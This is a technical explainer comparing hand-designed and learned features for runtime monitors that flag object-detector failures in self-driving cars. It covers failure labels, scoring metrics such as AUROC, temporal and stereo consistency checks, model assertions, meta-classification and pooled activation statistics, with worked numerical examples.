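# Hand-designed versus learned features for detecting object detector failures in autonomous driving

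## What a failure monitor does and what it can observe

An object detector is the program in a self-driving car that finds nearby vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in camera images or laser scans. Modern detectors are mostly deep neural networks, and even the best make mistakes. The most worrying mistake is a missed object, a real object for which the detector gives no matching box. The planning software then steers by a list of objects that looks complete. *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, a review of the field (Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, 2024), cites a 2018 case in which an automated Uber vehicle failed to detect and track a pedestrian with a bicycle correctly, and the pedestrian died.

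A runtime monitor is a separate program that estimates, while the car drives, whether the detector's output is trustworthy. Many papers call this introspection. The monitor cannot check the output against the right answer, because nobody has labeled the road ahead. Instead, it uses features, which are numbers computed from the image, the detector's boxes or the detector's internal layers. These numbers tend to differ between frames where the detector works and frames where it fails. A person can write the formula for a feature, or a second neural network can learn it from examples of failure. Researchers have built monitors both ways and disagree about which is better.

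### From image to boxes

The detector receives a camera image as a grid of pixel values and first passes it through the backbone, a stack of neural network layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the output of the previous layer. Each filter produces one channel, a grid of numbers called an activation map, with high values where the filter's pattern is present and low values elsewhere. ResNet-50, a backbone common in this literature, has four stages, which output 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels. The early stages produce large maps that follow fine detail such as edges, while the late stages produce small maps that correspond more closely to whole objects.

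The rest of the detector turns these maps into boxes. Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, first proposes regions that may hold an object and then classifies each region. One-stage detectors such as FCOS and YOLOv8 predict boxes straight from the maps, which is faster. Every box comes with a class, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The raw output contains far more boxes than there are objects, so a clean-up step removes near-duplicates and drops boxes that score below a threshold the engineers chose. Detectors for lidar, the car's laser scanner, do much the same with a point cloud (the 3D points the scanner returns) and output 3D boxes.

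### Matching boxes to real objects

To check whether a predicted box is right, researchers need images on which people have drawn the true boxes, called the ground truth. They compare a predicted box with a true one by intersection-over-union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 of the 5,000 pixels they cover together, so the IoU is 0.6. If the shift is 20 pixels, the IoU drops to 0.33.

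Under a common rule, a detected box matches a true object when their classes agree and their IoU is above 0.5. A box without a match is a false positive, and a true object without a match is a miss. The pedestrian whose box sits 20 pixels off therefore counts as missed, even though the detector responded to something there.

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that have a matching box. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve for one class. Its mean over all classes is the mean average precision (mAP), which *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) describes as the most common metric for detectors. Some benchmarks also average over several IoU thresholds.

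### Why confidence scores are not enough

The obvious way to monitor a detector is to raise an alarm when its confidence scores are low. This is a reasonable start for the boxes the detector outputs, but neural networks can be wrong with high confidence. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) therefore warns against using raw output scores to detect failures.

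Missed objects pose a more basic problem, because a confidence score belongs to a box. If there is no box around a pedestrian, there is no score for that pedestrian. Sometimes a candidate box fell just under the threshold, and a monitor with access to the discarded candidates could use it. But a missed object may leave no candidate at all, as Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) point out in *TRIM*, which presents a monitor for lidar detectors. The remaining scores in the frame all belong to other boxes and can all be high.

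*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) calls such cases silent failures. They are not rare. In the paper's experiments on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, the YOLOv8 detector found only 64.3% of the people when it kept boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5. The figure does not carry over to driving footage, but it gives an idea of how much a respectable detector can miss.

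### How researchers build and test a monitor

Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) set out the usual four-stage procedure in *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*. They divide a driving dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

1. Train the detector on the training part and freeze it, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run the frozen detector on the held-out parts, compare its boxes with the ground truth, and mark its failures.
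3. Train the monitor on the marked validation data, with the features as input and the marks as the answer to predict.
4. Test the monitor on the test part, which neither the detector nor the monitor has met before.

The held-out data matter because a detector usually does better on its training images than on new ones. A monitor trained on those same images would have fewer failures to learn from, and they might differ from the failures on new images. Zimmermann and colleagues, however, trained their monitor on images from the same COCO split as the detector, and kept a separate set for the final test. In video, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so frames from one drive should not end up on both sides of a split. For TRIM, Yatbaz and colleagues divided nuScenes, a dataset of 20-second driving scenes, by whole scenes, with 560 for training the monitor, 140 for tuning it and 150 for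 the test.

The failure label is the rule for deciding which frames count as failures. The 2024 study marks a frame as a failure when its mAP is below 0.5. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) instead marks a frame as a failure if even one real object has no matching box, because an average can hide a single miss. If a frame has two classes, vehicles and people, and the detector finds every car and one of two pedestrians with no false positives, average precision is 1.0 for vehicles and 0.5 for people. The mAP is then 0.75, so the 2024 rule does not mark the frame as a failure. Yatbaz and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and point to one of their own test frames, which was labeled "no error" even though the detector missed a cyclist.

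TRIM also uses a missed-object label, but a narrower one. It covers only road users up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side, and it counts two boxes as a match when their centres are within 3 metres of each other. Monitors trained on different labels learn to predict different things, so scores from studies that use different labels are not directly comparable.

### Alarms for frames and alarms for objects

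These labels all produce frame-level alarms, which apply to a whole image or point cloud. Such an alarm indicates that something is probably missing, but not what or where. Some object-level monitors estimate the IoU between each of the detector's boxes and the true object. This can reveal a badly placed box, but not an object without a box. Other object-level monitors search the scene for places where the detector probably missed something. The review by Yatbaz and colleagues describes one such system, by Yang and colleagues, which learns from camera images what missed objects have in common and uses no information from the detector at runtime. This approach is more complex, because a program that finds missed objects is close to being a second object detector.

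What the car can do after an alarm depends on its level of automation. At Level 3 of the SAE scale it can hand control back to the human driver, and at Level 4 it can carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as coming to a controlled stop. Ferreira and colleagues note that a handover can be dangerous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and so can emergency braking on a motorway.

### Scoring a monitor

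Missed failures and false alarms can both do harm, so evaluating a monitor takes at least two error rates. In a hypothetical example, a detector processes 1,000 frames and fails in 100 of them.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector failed | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Detector did not fail | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

The missed-alarm rate is the share of failures that the monitor does not flag, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of failure-free frames that it flags, here 270 out of 900, or 30%. Papers often call these the monitor's false negative rate and false positive rate, terms that are easy to confuse with the detector's own false negatives, which are missed objects. Because failures are rare in this example, a 30% false-alarm rate means that 270 of the 350 alarms, or 77%, are false. Accuracy would be misleading here because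 this monitor is right in 710 of the 1,000 frames, while one that never raised an alarm would be right in 900.

Both rates depend on a threshold. A monitor usually gives each frame a score and raises an alarm when the score passes the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but adds false alarms. To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of failures caught against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed frame has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure-free frame. The invented dataset has 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, so an AUROC of 0.8 would mean that the monitor gives the failed frame the higher score in 72,000 of them. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

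A monitor can have a good AUROC and still be unusable as an alarm. In the 2024 study, one variant of a monitor reached an AUROC of 0.81 on KITTI, a German driving dataset, but missed 71% of the failures at its operating threshold. TRIM's best version has an AUROC of 0.704. When set to catch 80% of the failing frames, it also raises an alarm on 50% of the good ones, and when set to catch 95%, on 76%. A car could not hand over control that often, and Yatbaz and colleagues offer TRIM as supporting evidence for a larger safety system rather than as a standalone alarm.

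The same TRIM experiments included a baseline that ranked frames by the detector's highest confidence score, treating a low maximum as a warning. Its AUROC was 0.436, which is worse than guessing. The TRIM team thinks this is probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects in total, which raises the highest score among them. The result is evidence against using the maximum score alone, but a fuller set of statistics about the boxes might do better.

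### The range from hand-designed to learned features

A monitor can observe the detector's input sensor data, its internal activation maps, the bounding boxes it outputs, or data from elsewhere in the car. The features monitors use also differ in how much of the formula a person wrote.

Statistics of the detector's output are the clearest example of hand-designed features. One set, which Zhang and colleagues proposed and the 2024 study adapted, includes the number of boxes, the smallest and the mean box size, and the minimum, mean and maximum confidence. It also includes a few properties of the image, such as the number of corners. A person chose each of these quantities, and their values can be checked for a given frame.

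Checking whether views agree also relies on human reasoning. The left and right cameras should show the same objects, and a car that a tracking program has been following should not vanish from the detector's output from one frame to the next. If two views disagree, at least one is wrong. But the check can't reveal an error that both views share, such as a cyclist missing from both cameras' detections.

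Pooled activation statistics are partly hand-designed and partly learned. A person picks the formula, typically the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each activation map, but the detector learns the filters that produce the maps. Three statistics for each of the 2,048 maps in ResNet-50's last stage make 6,144 numbers per frame. The arithmetic is transparent, but hardly any of these numbers has a meaning that an engineer could state, unlike "number of boxes".

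With learned monitor features, training also determines the formula that computes the features. Yatbaz and colleagues feed whole activation maps into a second network, a ResNet-18, and train it on the failure labels so that its filters learn to detect patterns associated with failure. Keser and Knoll combine the two approaches. They reduce each map to its mean, a step chosen by hand, and then train an attention mechanism that learns how much weight to give each stage of the backbone.

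A monitor can also compare the detector with a second network. Zimmermann and colleagues use DINO, a general-purpose vision network that learned from images without labels. Their monitor converts each network's features into a short vector and treats a wide angle between the two vectors as a sign of failure. Out-of-distribution detection is related, but it flags inputs unlike the training data rather than detector failures. These differ because a detector can work on unfamiliar scenes and fail on familiar ones.

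"Hand-designed" and "learned" are two ends of a range, and most monitors contain some of each. Even most hand-designed monitors learn their final decision rule by training a classifier, often a small neural network, on failure labels. The classifier learns which combinations of box counts, confidences or pooled statistics should trigger an alarm. The TRIM experiments give a rough idea of how much this training helps. With the same 3,200 pooled statistics per frame, a simple measure of distance from failure-free training frames reached an AUROC of 0.617, and a trained network that processed one frame at a time reached 0.679.

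## The case for hand-designed features of the detector's output

Objects persist from one moment to the next and look much the same from two nearby viewpoints, so hand-designed features can treat inconsistent boxes as a sign of an error. Computing these features requires only the boxes, so they also work when a carmaker buys a detector and cannot inspect its internals.

*Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) also argues that a monitor has little left to find in the image the detector used, because the detector presumably makes full use of it. A second image, taken a moment later or from slightly to one side, contains evidence the detector didn't have. This argument is too strong if taken literally, since the TRIM monitor does better than chance with one frame at a time, but it explains why the best-developed monitors of this kind compare two views.

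### From a missing box to an alarm

Ramanagopal and colleagues built their system to find only missed objects. They argue that false positives are easier to notice, because a test car brakes or swerves for something that isn't there, and that detectors at the time missed far more objects than they falsely detected.

The temporal method uses a tracker, which follows each detected object through the video and predicts its box in the current frame. The system pairs these predicted boxes with the detector's current boxes to maximize their overlap, and accepts only pairs with an IoU of at least 0.5. Each unpaired predicted box becomes a hypothesis, a place where the detector may have missed an object.

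The stereo method replaces the tracker with a second camera. A matching algorithm estimates the disparity, which is how far each pixel shifts between the left and right images. The system shifts a box from one image by the median disparity inside it and looks for a matching detection in the other image. If there is none, the shifted box becomes a hypothesis.

Many hypotheses are wrong. The tracker may have drifted or be following the same car twice. Disparity estimates are poor for small objects, and a car visible to the right camera can be hidden from the left. The system therefore describes each hypothesis with 11 features, plus track length for the temporal method, and a classifier uses these to predict whether the miss is real.

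Here is an invented example. A tracker has followed a car for eight frames, in images 1,200 pixels wide and 400 tall. In the ninth frame it predicts a box 60 pixels wide and 40 tall, centred 130 pixels to the right of the image centre and 10 pixels below it. The only detection nearby belongs to a neighbouring car and overlaps the predicted box with an IoU of 0.17. That is too little for a match, so the predicted box becomes a hypothesis with these features:

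| Feature | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Horizontal and vertical position | 0.108 and 0.025 |
| Width and height | 0.05 and 0.10 |
| Confidence of the hypothesis | 0.85 |
| Number of detections overlapping it | 1 |
| Median overlap of those detections | 0.17 |
| Median confidence of those detections | 0.95 |
| Number of other tracks overlapping it | 1 |
| Median overlap of those tracks | 0.17 |
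| Median confidence of those tracks | 0.90 |
| Length of the track | 8 frames |

Positions and sizes are fractions of the image's width and height, which keeps them comparable between cameras with different resolutions.

The classifier is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each apply a series of threshold tests to the features. The forest in the study had 30 trees. If 24 of them classify the example as a real miss, its score is 0.8, and with an alarm threshold of 0.5 the monitor raises an alarm. Suppose instead that the nearby detection overlaps the hypothesis by 0.45 and that another track follows that detection. The hypothesis is then probably a loose duplicate around a car the detector did find. If only 4 of the 30 trees classify it as a miss, the score is 0.13 and the monitor raises no alarm.

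### What the inconsistency monitor found

Training and testing this system takes a lot of labeled stereo video, so Ramanagopal and colleagues generated 104 sequences (80,655 image pairs) from a video game. They trained three detectors (SSD, Faster R-CNN and RRC) on a separate set of game images, and the tracker and random forests on 12 of the sequences. They tested on the other 92 and on real driving video from KITTI, whose labels they used only for scoring. All the tests covered only cars.

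The score is average precision over the hypotheses, ranked by the forest's estimate of how likely each one is to be a real miss. The naive baseline flags every hypothesis.

| Detector | Method | KITTI, naive | KITTI, forest | Game video, naive | Game video, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRC | Temporal | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| RRC | Stereo | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Faster R-CNN | Temporal | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
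| Faster R-CNN | Stereo | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| SSD | Temporal | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| SSD | Stereo | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.77 |

The naive baseline ranks all hypotheses equally, so its average precision should roughly equal the share of hypotheses that are real misses. By that estimate, about 87% of the temporal hypotheses on KITTI are correct before any classifier is applied when the detector is RRC, the most accurate of the three. The forest raises average precision to 0.94. It helps much more with the weaker detectors, whose false positives produce many spurious hypotheses.

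The KITTI columns are the best evidence for this approach, because the detectors, tracker and forests were all trained only on game images. A forest whose inputs are overlaps, sizes and counts can't learn to depend on how game graphics look. But the higher scores on KITTI don't mean that the monitor works better on real roads. Ramanagopal and colleagues attribute the difference to the game video's many small and heavily occluded cars, which the KITTI evaluation ignores. The detectors also did poorly on KITTI, with average precisions between 0.45 and 0.68 at a strict IoU threshold of 0.7, so the monitor had many misses to find. How it would do with a current detector that seldom misses a car is an open question.

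They also ran the system on unlabeled footage from Oxford, this time with everything trained on KITTI. For RRC it flagged 6,272 misses in overcast weather and 5,798 in sunshine, from similar numbers of images. Without labels, there is no way to tell how many of these were real.

The temporal and stereo methods mostly flagged different misses. With RRC on KITTI, the temporal method flagged 1,335 and the stereo method 1,509, but only 493 were common to both. On the game video, they flagged 13,205 and 8,572, and the overlap of 2,637 was a smaller share of each total. Using both methods would therefore find many more misses than using either alone.

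### Objects the detector never finds

The small overlap also shows that one method alone can leave many misses unflagged. On KITTI, the temporal method flagged only a third of the misses that the stereo method flagged, despite its average precision of 0.94. That score can be high because it covers only the tracker's hypotheses. Suppose a detector misses 100 cars and the tracker produces a hypothesis for 30 of them. A forest that ranks those 30 above every false hypothesis has an average precision of 1.0, even though it raises no alarm for the other 70 cars.

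Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge the main cause, which is that the tracker has nothing to follow if the detector never finds an object, and there is no box to shift if neither camera's image yields a detection. In their example, a car pulls out of a driveway and the detector first finds it ten frames later, when a collision may already have happened. The tracker can't supply a hypothesis for those ten frames either. This is a serious gap, because a detector that systematically fails on some kind of object will tend to fail in every frame and from both cameras. Trackers also struggle with crowded scenes and heavy occlusion.

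Ramanagopal and colleagues also added the flagged misses to the detector's output as if they were ordinary detections and recomputed the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. It rose from 84.0% to 87.5% for RRC and from 69.6% to 73.9% for SSD, but only from 80.2% to 81.0% for Faster R-CNN. Computing the features and running the forest takes about 5 milliseconds per frame, which is fast enough for use in a moving car, though they mainly intended the method for searching a test fleet's recordings for failures.

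### Rules that engineers write themselves

A monitor can also do without the classifier if an engineer writes down what a correct output must look like. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan et al., 2020) calls such a rule a model assertion. It is a function in ordinary code that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, where 0 means the rule found nothing wrong. One of the paper's assertions projects the lidar detector's 3D boxes into the camera image and counts those that no camera box overlaps. If lidar finds five vehicles and the camera detector finds four of them, the severity is 1. One of the detectors must be wrong, but the rule doesn't identify which.

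The flicker assertion applies to video. It allows an object to appear or disappear only once within any window of T seconds, where an engineer chooses T. An object that appears, disappears and appears again within that window breaks the rule. Similar assertions flag boxes that appear too briefly and groups of three vehicle boxes that overlap implausibly.

Kang and colleagues checked 50 random alarms from each assertion by hand. The detector had made an error in 98% of the sensor-disagreement alarms, 96% of the flicker alarms, 88% of the brief-appearance alarms and 100% of the overlap alarms. Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code. Some of the errors they exposed were around the 94th percentile of the detector's confidence scores, so a monitor that flags only low-confidence detections would miss them.

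These figures are impressive for such simple rules, but they cover only the alarms that went off. Kang and colleagues didn't count the errors that broke no rule, so the missed-alarm rate is unknown. The flicker results come from street-traffic video. On the nuScenes driving data, the team used only the sensor comparison and the overlap rule, because they judged the frames, at two per second, too far apart for the flicker rule. The camera detector there had an mAP of just 10.6% before retraining, and when a detector is that weak, a disagreement is very likely to be a real error.

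Other researchers write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold at different times. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, present a tool that checks them while the car drives. One of their rules requires every confidently detected object to have been there a frame earlier:

*For every object a in the current frame: if confidence(a) > 0.8 and a lies inside the image margins, then the previous frame contains an object b with the same identity as a and confidence(b) > 0.7.*

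The identities come from a tracker, and the margins prevent false alarms at the image's edges, where objects enter and leave. Suppose the detector finds a cyclist with confidence 0.91 in frame 10, misses her in frame 11 and finds her again with confidence 0.88 in frame 12. The rule holds in frame 11 because it applies only to objects detected in the current frame. Her reappearance breaks the rule in frame 12, so the alarm comes one frame late, after the detector has recovered. If she never reappears, there is no alarm at all. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van also breaks the rule, even if the detector finds him immediately. An engineer could add a rule for objects that disappear, but every such rule needs exceptions for objects that really do enter or leave view.

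Balakrishnan and colleagues tried the tool in a driving simulator, with a cyclist on a poorly lit road and a partly hidden pedestrian. They measured only computing time, which for this rule rose from 0.007 milliseconds per frame with two objects to 0.54 milliseconds with ten. The checks are therefore fast enough to run live, but the experiments don't show how many detector failures they would find.

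Recent work has put such rules into real cars. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs several detectors side by side and compares their objects within a "Safe Zone", an area around the car that depends on its speed, steering angle and braking distance. A majority of the detectors must confirm each object there, and the tolerances for differences in class, distance and size come from a formal hazard analysis. Checking only this zone avoids alarms about distant objects that don't matter yet.

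In a car-park test, the team stuck a poster of a car on a box. The camera detector classified it as a truck, the lidar detector assigned it no vehicle class, and the disagreement triggered an emergency stop. This was a single demonstration with no error rates, and the camera detector's mistake was a false positive.

Boxes that are consistent over time can still be wrong. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) found that, with fixed roadside lidar, 60% of false "person" boxes were in spots where the detector reported a person in at least half of all frames, compared with only 19% of true ones.

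A more general objection is that a rule about "the same object" or "inside the margins" works only if some program reliably turns sensor data into those terms. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) that the learned modules that do this conversion are often slow and brittle. The researchers still use temporal logic, but apply it to a neural network's internal representations. They tested this on robots handling objects, so their results don't show whether it would help a car.

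### Statistics of a single frame

Some monitors need neither video nor a second sensor. Zhang, Oymak and Chen (2021) proposed small models that treat a neural network as a black box and estimate its performance from its outputs. For object detection, Yatbaz and colleagues tested the box and image statistics described earlier, known as the handcrafted image and model features. The set includes box counts, box sizes, confidences, the number of corners (points where brightness changes sharply in two directions), the image size, the entropy of the colour histogram, and scores for the importance of the predicted classes and locations.

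Entropy measures how evenly the pixels spread over the possible colours. If *p*ᵢ is the share of pixels in colour bin *i*, the entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ. It is 0 when all pixels fall into one bin and 4 bits when they spread evenly over 16 bins. A dark or foggy scene tends to have low entropy and few corners, while a busy street tends to have many corners. A classifier could then learn which of these conditions go with detector failures.

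Most of these numbers, however, depend on the scene as much as on the detector's performance. A frame with two boxes may contain two cars that the detector found, or five cars of which it missed three. The corner count may help a little, since few boxes are more suspicious in a cluttered image than on an empty road, but buildings and trees have corners too. Image size is constant for a given camera, so it adds nothing within one car. The features also took about 204 milliseconds per frame to compute in the 2024 study, and were the weakest of the sets it compared.

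### Judging one box at a time

Hand-designed statistics do better on the narrower question of whether a particular box is correct. In meta-classification, a second model classifies each of the detector's boxes as a true or false positive. *MetaDetect* (Schubert, Kahl and Rottmann, 2020) draws most of its features from the near-duplicate boxes that the detector's clean-up step normally discards. The box that survives this step is more likely to be correct if many candidates clustered around the same place. For example, if two boxes both score 0.6, one that replaced 14 near-duplicates is more likely to be correct than one that replaced none.

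For each surviving box, MetaDetect computes 46 numbers plus the probability of each class. They include:

- the box's four coordinates, score, area and perimeter
- the number of candidates in its cluster
- the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of those seven quantities over the cluster
- the same four statistics for how much the discarded candidates overlap the surviving box

The remaining six features are the overlap with the highest-scoring discarded candidate and five ratios of area to perimeter. All of them come from the detector's ordinary output before clean-up, so the method requires access to the discarded candidates but not to the network's layers.

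A gradient-boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees, then predicts whether the box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with a real object. On KITTI, for YOLOv3 boxes with a score of at least 0.5, it reached an AUROC of 0.964, against 0.918 for a model that used only the score. On COCO the gain was larger, from 0.806 to 0.898. The average gain across all the detectors, datasets and thresholds tested was 2.3 percentage points. The detector's own score already predicted well whether a box was correct, and adding the other statistics consistently improved the prediction.

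These AUROCs are much higher than those for the frame-level monitors in the previous section, but the task is easier because each example is a box the detector has already output. MetaDetect can detect phantom objects and badly placed boxes but, like the confidence scores, it can't reveal an object that has no box.

Some of the detector's apparent mistakes were errors in the labels. Schubert and colleagues found boxes that matched no labeled object but that their model rated as very likely correct, and the images showed real objects that the annotators had missed. Failure labels for any monitor contain some errors of this kind.

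Later work extends the approach to other sensors and purposes. *LMD* (2023) applies it to lidar with 90 features per box, including the number of laser points inside the box and the number of candidates around it. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) estimates a detector's performance without labels, using how well the final boxes agree with the discarded candidates and how confident those candidates are. This estimate could reveal that a detector does badly in a new city, but it measures overall performance and doesn't detect failures in the current frame.

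### Recovering discarded boxes

Meta-classification can recover some missed objects if it is also applied to the candidates that the detector would normally discard. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) describes MetaFusion, a procedure that lowers the detector's score threshold to keep more candidates and then uses the meta-classifier to remove the false ones. For example, it can keep a pedestrian's box that scored just under the original threshold.

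Zhou and Jia (2026), in *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors*, measured how much this can recover. They kept up to 1,000 candidates per image from a Faster R-CNN detector, with scores as low as 0.005, and trained a model to rescore them using statistics adapted from MetaDetect. They tested it on photographs of crowds containing 7,246 people in total.

| Method | People found | Boxes matching no labeled person |
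|---|---|---|
| Detector's standard output | 5,684 | 1,342 |
| Raw scores with tuned threshold and clean-up | 5,848 | 1,387 |
| MetaDetect-style statistics | 6,002 | 1,392 |

The statistics recovered 318 more people than the standard output but also produced 50 more unmatched boxes. Tuning the threshold and the clean-up step, without any new features, achieved about half of that gain, 164 people. If a monitor beats only a detector's default settings, much of its advantage may come from those settings being poorly tuned.

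Zhou and Jia also tried a different set of 100 features, which combined class probabilities, box geometry and agreement with the detector's standard output. This set found 6,004 people, almost the same total, but each set found about 150 people that the other missed. The temporal and stereo methods also had similar scores but quite different failures.

The gains shrank on new data. On 223 video frames of pedestrians, with the model and threshold unchanged, the standard output found 2,981 of 4,491 people, the MetaDetect-style statistics found 3,000, and the 100-feature set found 3,030. On a third dataset of everyday photographs, the 100-feature set did not improve results in the main test.

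Even on the crowd photographs, 1,244 people still had no matching box after the rescoring. The model may have ranked a usable candidate too low for some of them. Where the detector had produced no candidate to rescore, any sign of the missed person would have to come from another view or from inside the network.

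## The case for fixed statistics of the detector's internal activations

When a detector misses a pedestrian, it may produce no box for her, not even a candidate that it later rejects, but its backbone has still processed her pixels. If some of the backbone's filters responded to her, the activation maps contain evidence that the later stages discarded. A monitor can use that evidence without a second camera or a tracker. The maps are very large, so the simplest approach is to reduce each one to a few fixed statistics, such as its mean and maximum, and train a small classifier on those.

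### Where the detector loses an object

*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) traced missed objects back through two detectors to find the step that lost them. In Faster R-CNN, 77.5% of the misses on COCO happened at the classification step. The detector had a box with an IoU of at least 0.5 around the object, but its classifier scored the box too low, assigned the wrong class, or ranked it below a badly placed box that then replaced it. For RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, the share was 94%. The most common fault in both detectors was scoring every well-placed box as background.

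The RetinaNet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. That detector starts from more than 160,000 boxes spread densely over a 640 × 480 image, so a few will fit almost any object whether or not the network responded to it. Faster R-CNN keeps only 1,000 regions, which one part of the network has selected as likely to contain an object. When one of those regions fits a missed pedestrian, the detector probably responded to the pedestrian at first and failed at a later stage.

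Another 20% of Faster R-CNN's misses had no well-placed region. For these misses, a monitor could find evidence only in the backbone's feature maps, but Miller and colleagues did not test whether the backbone had responded to the missed objects.

### An alarm for missed traffic signs

An early monitor searched the maps for such responses directly. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, noticed that when a detector misses a traffic sign, some region of its activation maps is usually still "excited", meaning that its values are high. Their monitor works in four steps:

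1. Take one of the detector's layers and keep the highest value across all channels at each position, which gives a single grid.
2. Set high values to 1 and the rest to 0, and draw a box around each connected region of 1s where the detector has reported no sign.
3. For each region, record the maximum of every channel inside it. The detector has 4,640 suitable channels, so each region gets 4,640 numbers.
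4. Classify the region as a failure (a missed sign) or an "imposter" (something else that excited the network).

In training, a region counts as a failure if its IoU with a real sign is at least 0.5. At a setting that caught 80% of the failures, 90.0% of the alarms were correct on Belgian test images and 90.8% on German ones, although all the training images were Belgian. At the same recall, a separate image classifier trained to judge the candidates that the detector had discarded was correct in only 49.0% of its alarms on the Belgian images.

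The 80% figure covers only regions that the second step found. A missed sign that excites no region is left out of the calculation, just as the inconsistency monitor's score left out cars that the tracker never followed. Traffic signs are also an easy case because they have standard shapes and strong colours. However, the method does locate the suspected miss, while later monitors of this family omit the location for simplicity.

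### What pooling keeps and what it loses

Pooling summarizes a whole activation map at once. Take two maps of 2 × 2 cells, with the cells written row by row:

| Map | Mean | Maximum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0, 0, 4] | 1 | 4 | 1.73 |
| [1, 1, 1, 1] | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. For the first map, the squared distances are 1, 1, 1 and 9, which average 3, so the standard deviation is about 1.73. The maximum and the standard deviation can separate a filter that responded strongly in one place from a filter that responded weakly everywhere, which the mean alone can't do.

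This matters more on realistic maps, where a distant pedestrian covers only a few cells. Suppose a map has 100 × 100 cells, all 0 except for a 3 × 3 patch with the value 4. The mean is 0.0036, which ordinary variation between scenes easily hides. The standard deviation is 0.12 and the maximum is still 4.

Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, measured how the choice of statistics affects out-of-distribution detection with image classifiers. With one classifier, a monitor that used only the mean of each activation map accepted 69.1% of unfamiliar images as familiar, at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. Adding a multiple of each map's standard deviation to its mean cut the error to 37.2%, but replacing the mean with the maximum cut it only to 66.7%. These results support the general point that means alone can leave out useful information. They don't show which statistics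 a failure monitor should use, because detecting unfamiliar images is a different task from detecting detector failures.

Pooling discards location, so if the 4 in the first map moves to another corner, all three statistics stay the same. The statistics also don't show whether two filters responded in the same place. They are the same whether a wheel filter and a window filter both peak on one car, or the wheel filter peaks on the left of the image and the window filter on the right.

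Reducing each activation map to a few fixed statistics makes the classifier less likely to overfit, that is, to mistake chance patterns in the training frames for signs of failure. For an image of 1,280 × 384 pixels, ResNet-50's last stage produces 2,048 maps of 40 × 12 cells, or 983,040 numbers. Three statistics per map reduce that to 6,144. Overfitting is still possible, because labeled data is limited. KITTI has 7,481 labeled images, so if the monitor is trained on one of the 20% shares of a 60/20/20 split, it has only about 1,500 examples, which is few for 6,144 inputs.

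### Predicting bad frames from three statistics

In *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2021) built the monitor that made this approach known. They used Faster R-CNN, with a ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 backbone, to find cars and people in KITTI and in BDD, a large collection of driving videos.

They calculated the mAP of every held-out frame and labelled the lowest *k* percent as failures, leaving the choice of *k* to the application. With *k* = 20 and 1,500 frames, the 300 worst frames would be failures however good the detector is, because a better detector only raises the mAP cut-off. The label covers false positives and badly placed boxes as well as missed objects.

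For each frame, the monitor calculates the mean, maximum and standard deviation of every map in the backbone's last layer and joins them into one vector. A small fully connected network then estimates the probability that the frame is a failure. During training, it randomly switches off half of its units at each step, a standard precaution against overfitting called dropout. Rahman and colleagues also tried the statistics separately and in pairs, with these AUROCs:

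| Statistics | KITTI, ResNet-18 | KITTI, ResNet-50 | BDD, ResNet-18 | BDD, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.876 | 0.822 | 0.800 | 0.777 |
| Maximum | 0.887 | 0.819 | 0.811 | 0.790 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.879 | 0.855 | 0.815 | 0.791 |
| Mean and maximum | 0.898 | 0.841 | 0.818 | 0.793 |
| All three | 0.902 | 0.846 | 0.820 | 0.795 |

The mean alone does well, and using all three statistics improves on it by about 0.02 in every column. Adding the standard deviation to the mean and maximum gains at most 0.005, and on KITTI with ResNet-50, the mean and standard deviation do better than all three. The paper reports one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated training runs, so differences this small may be due to chance.

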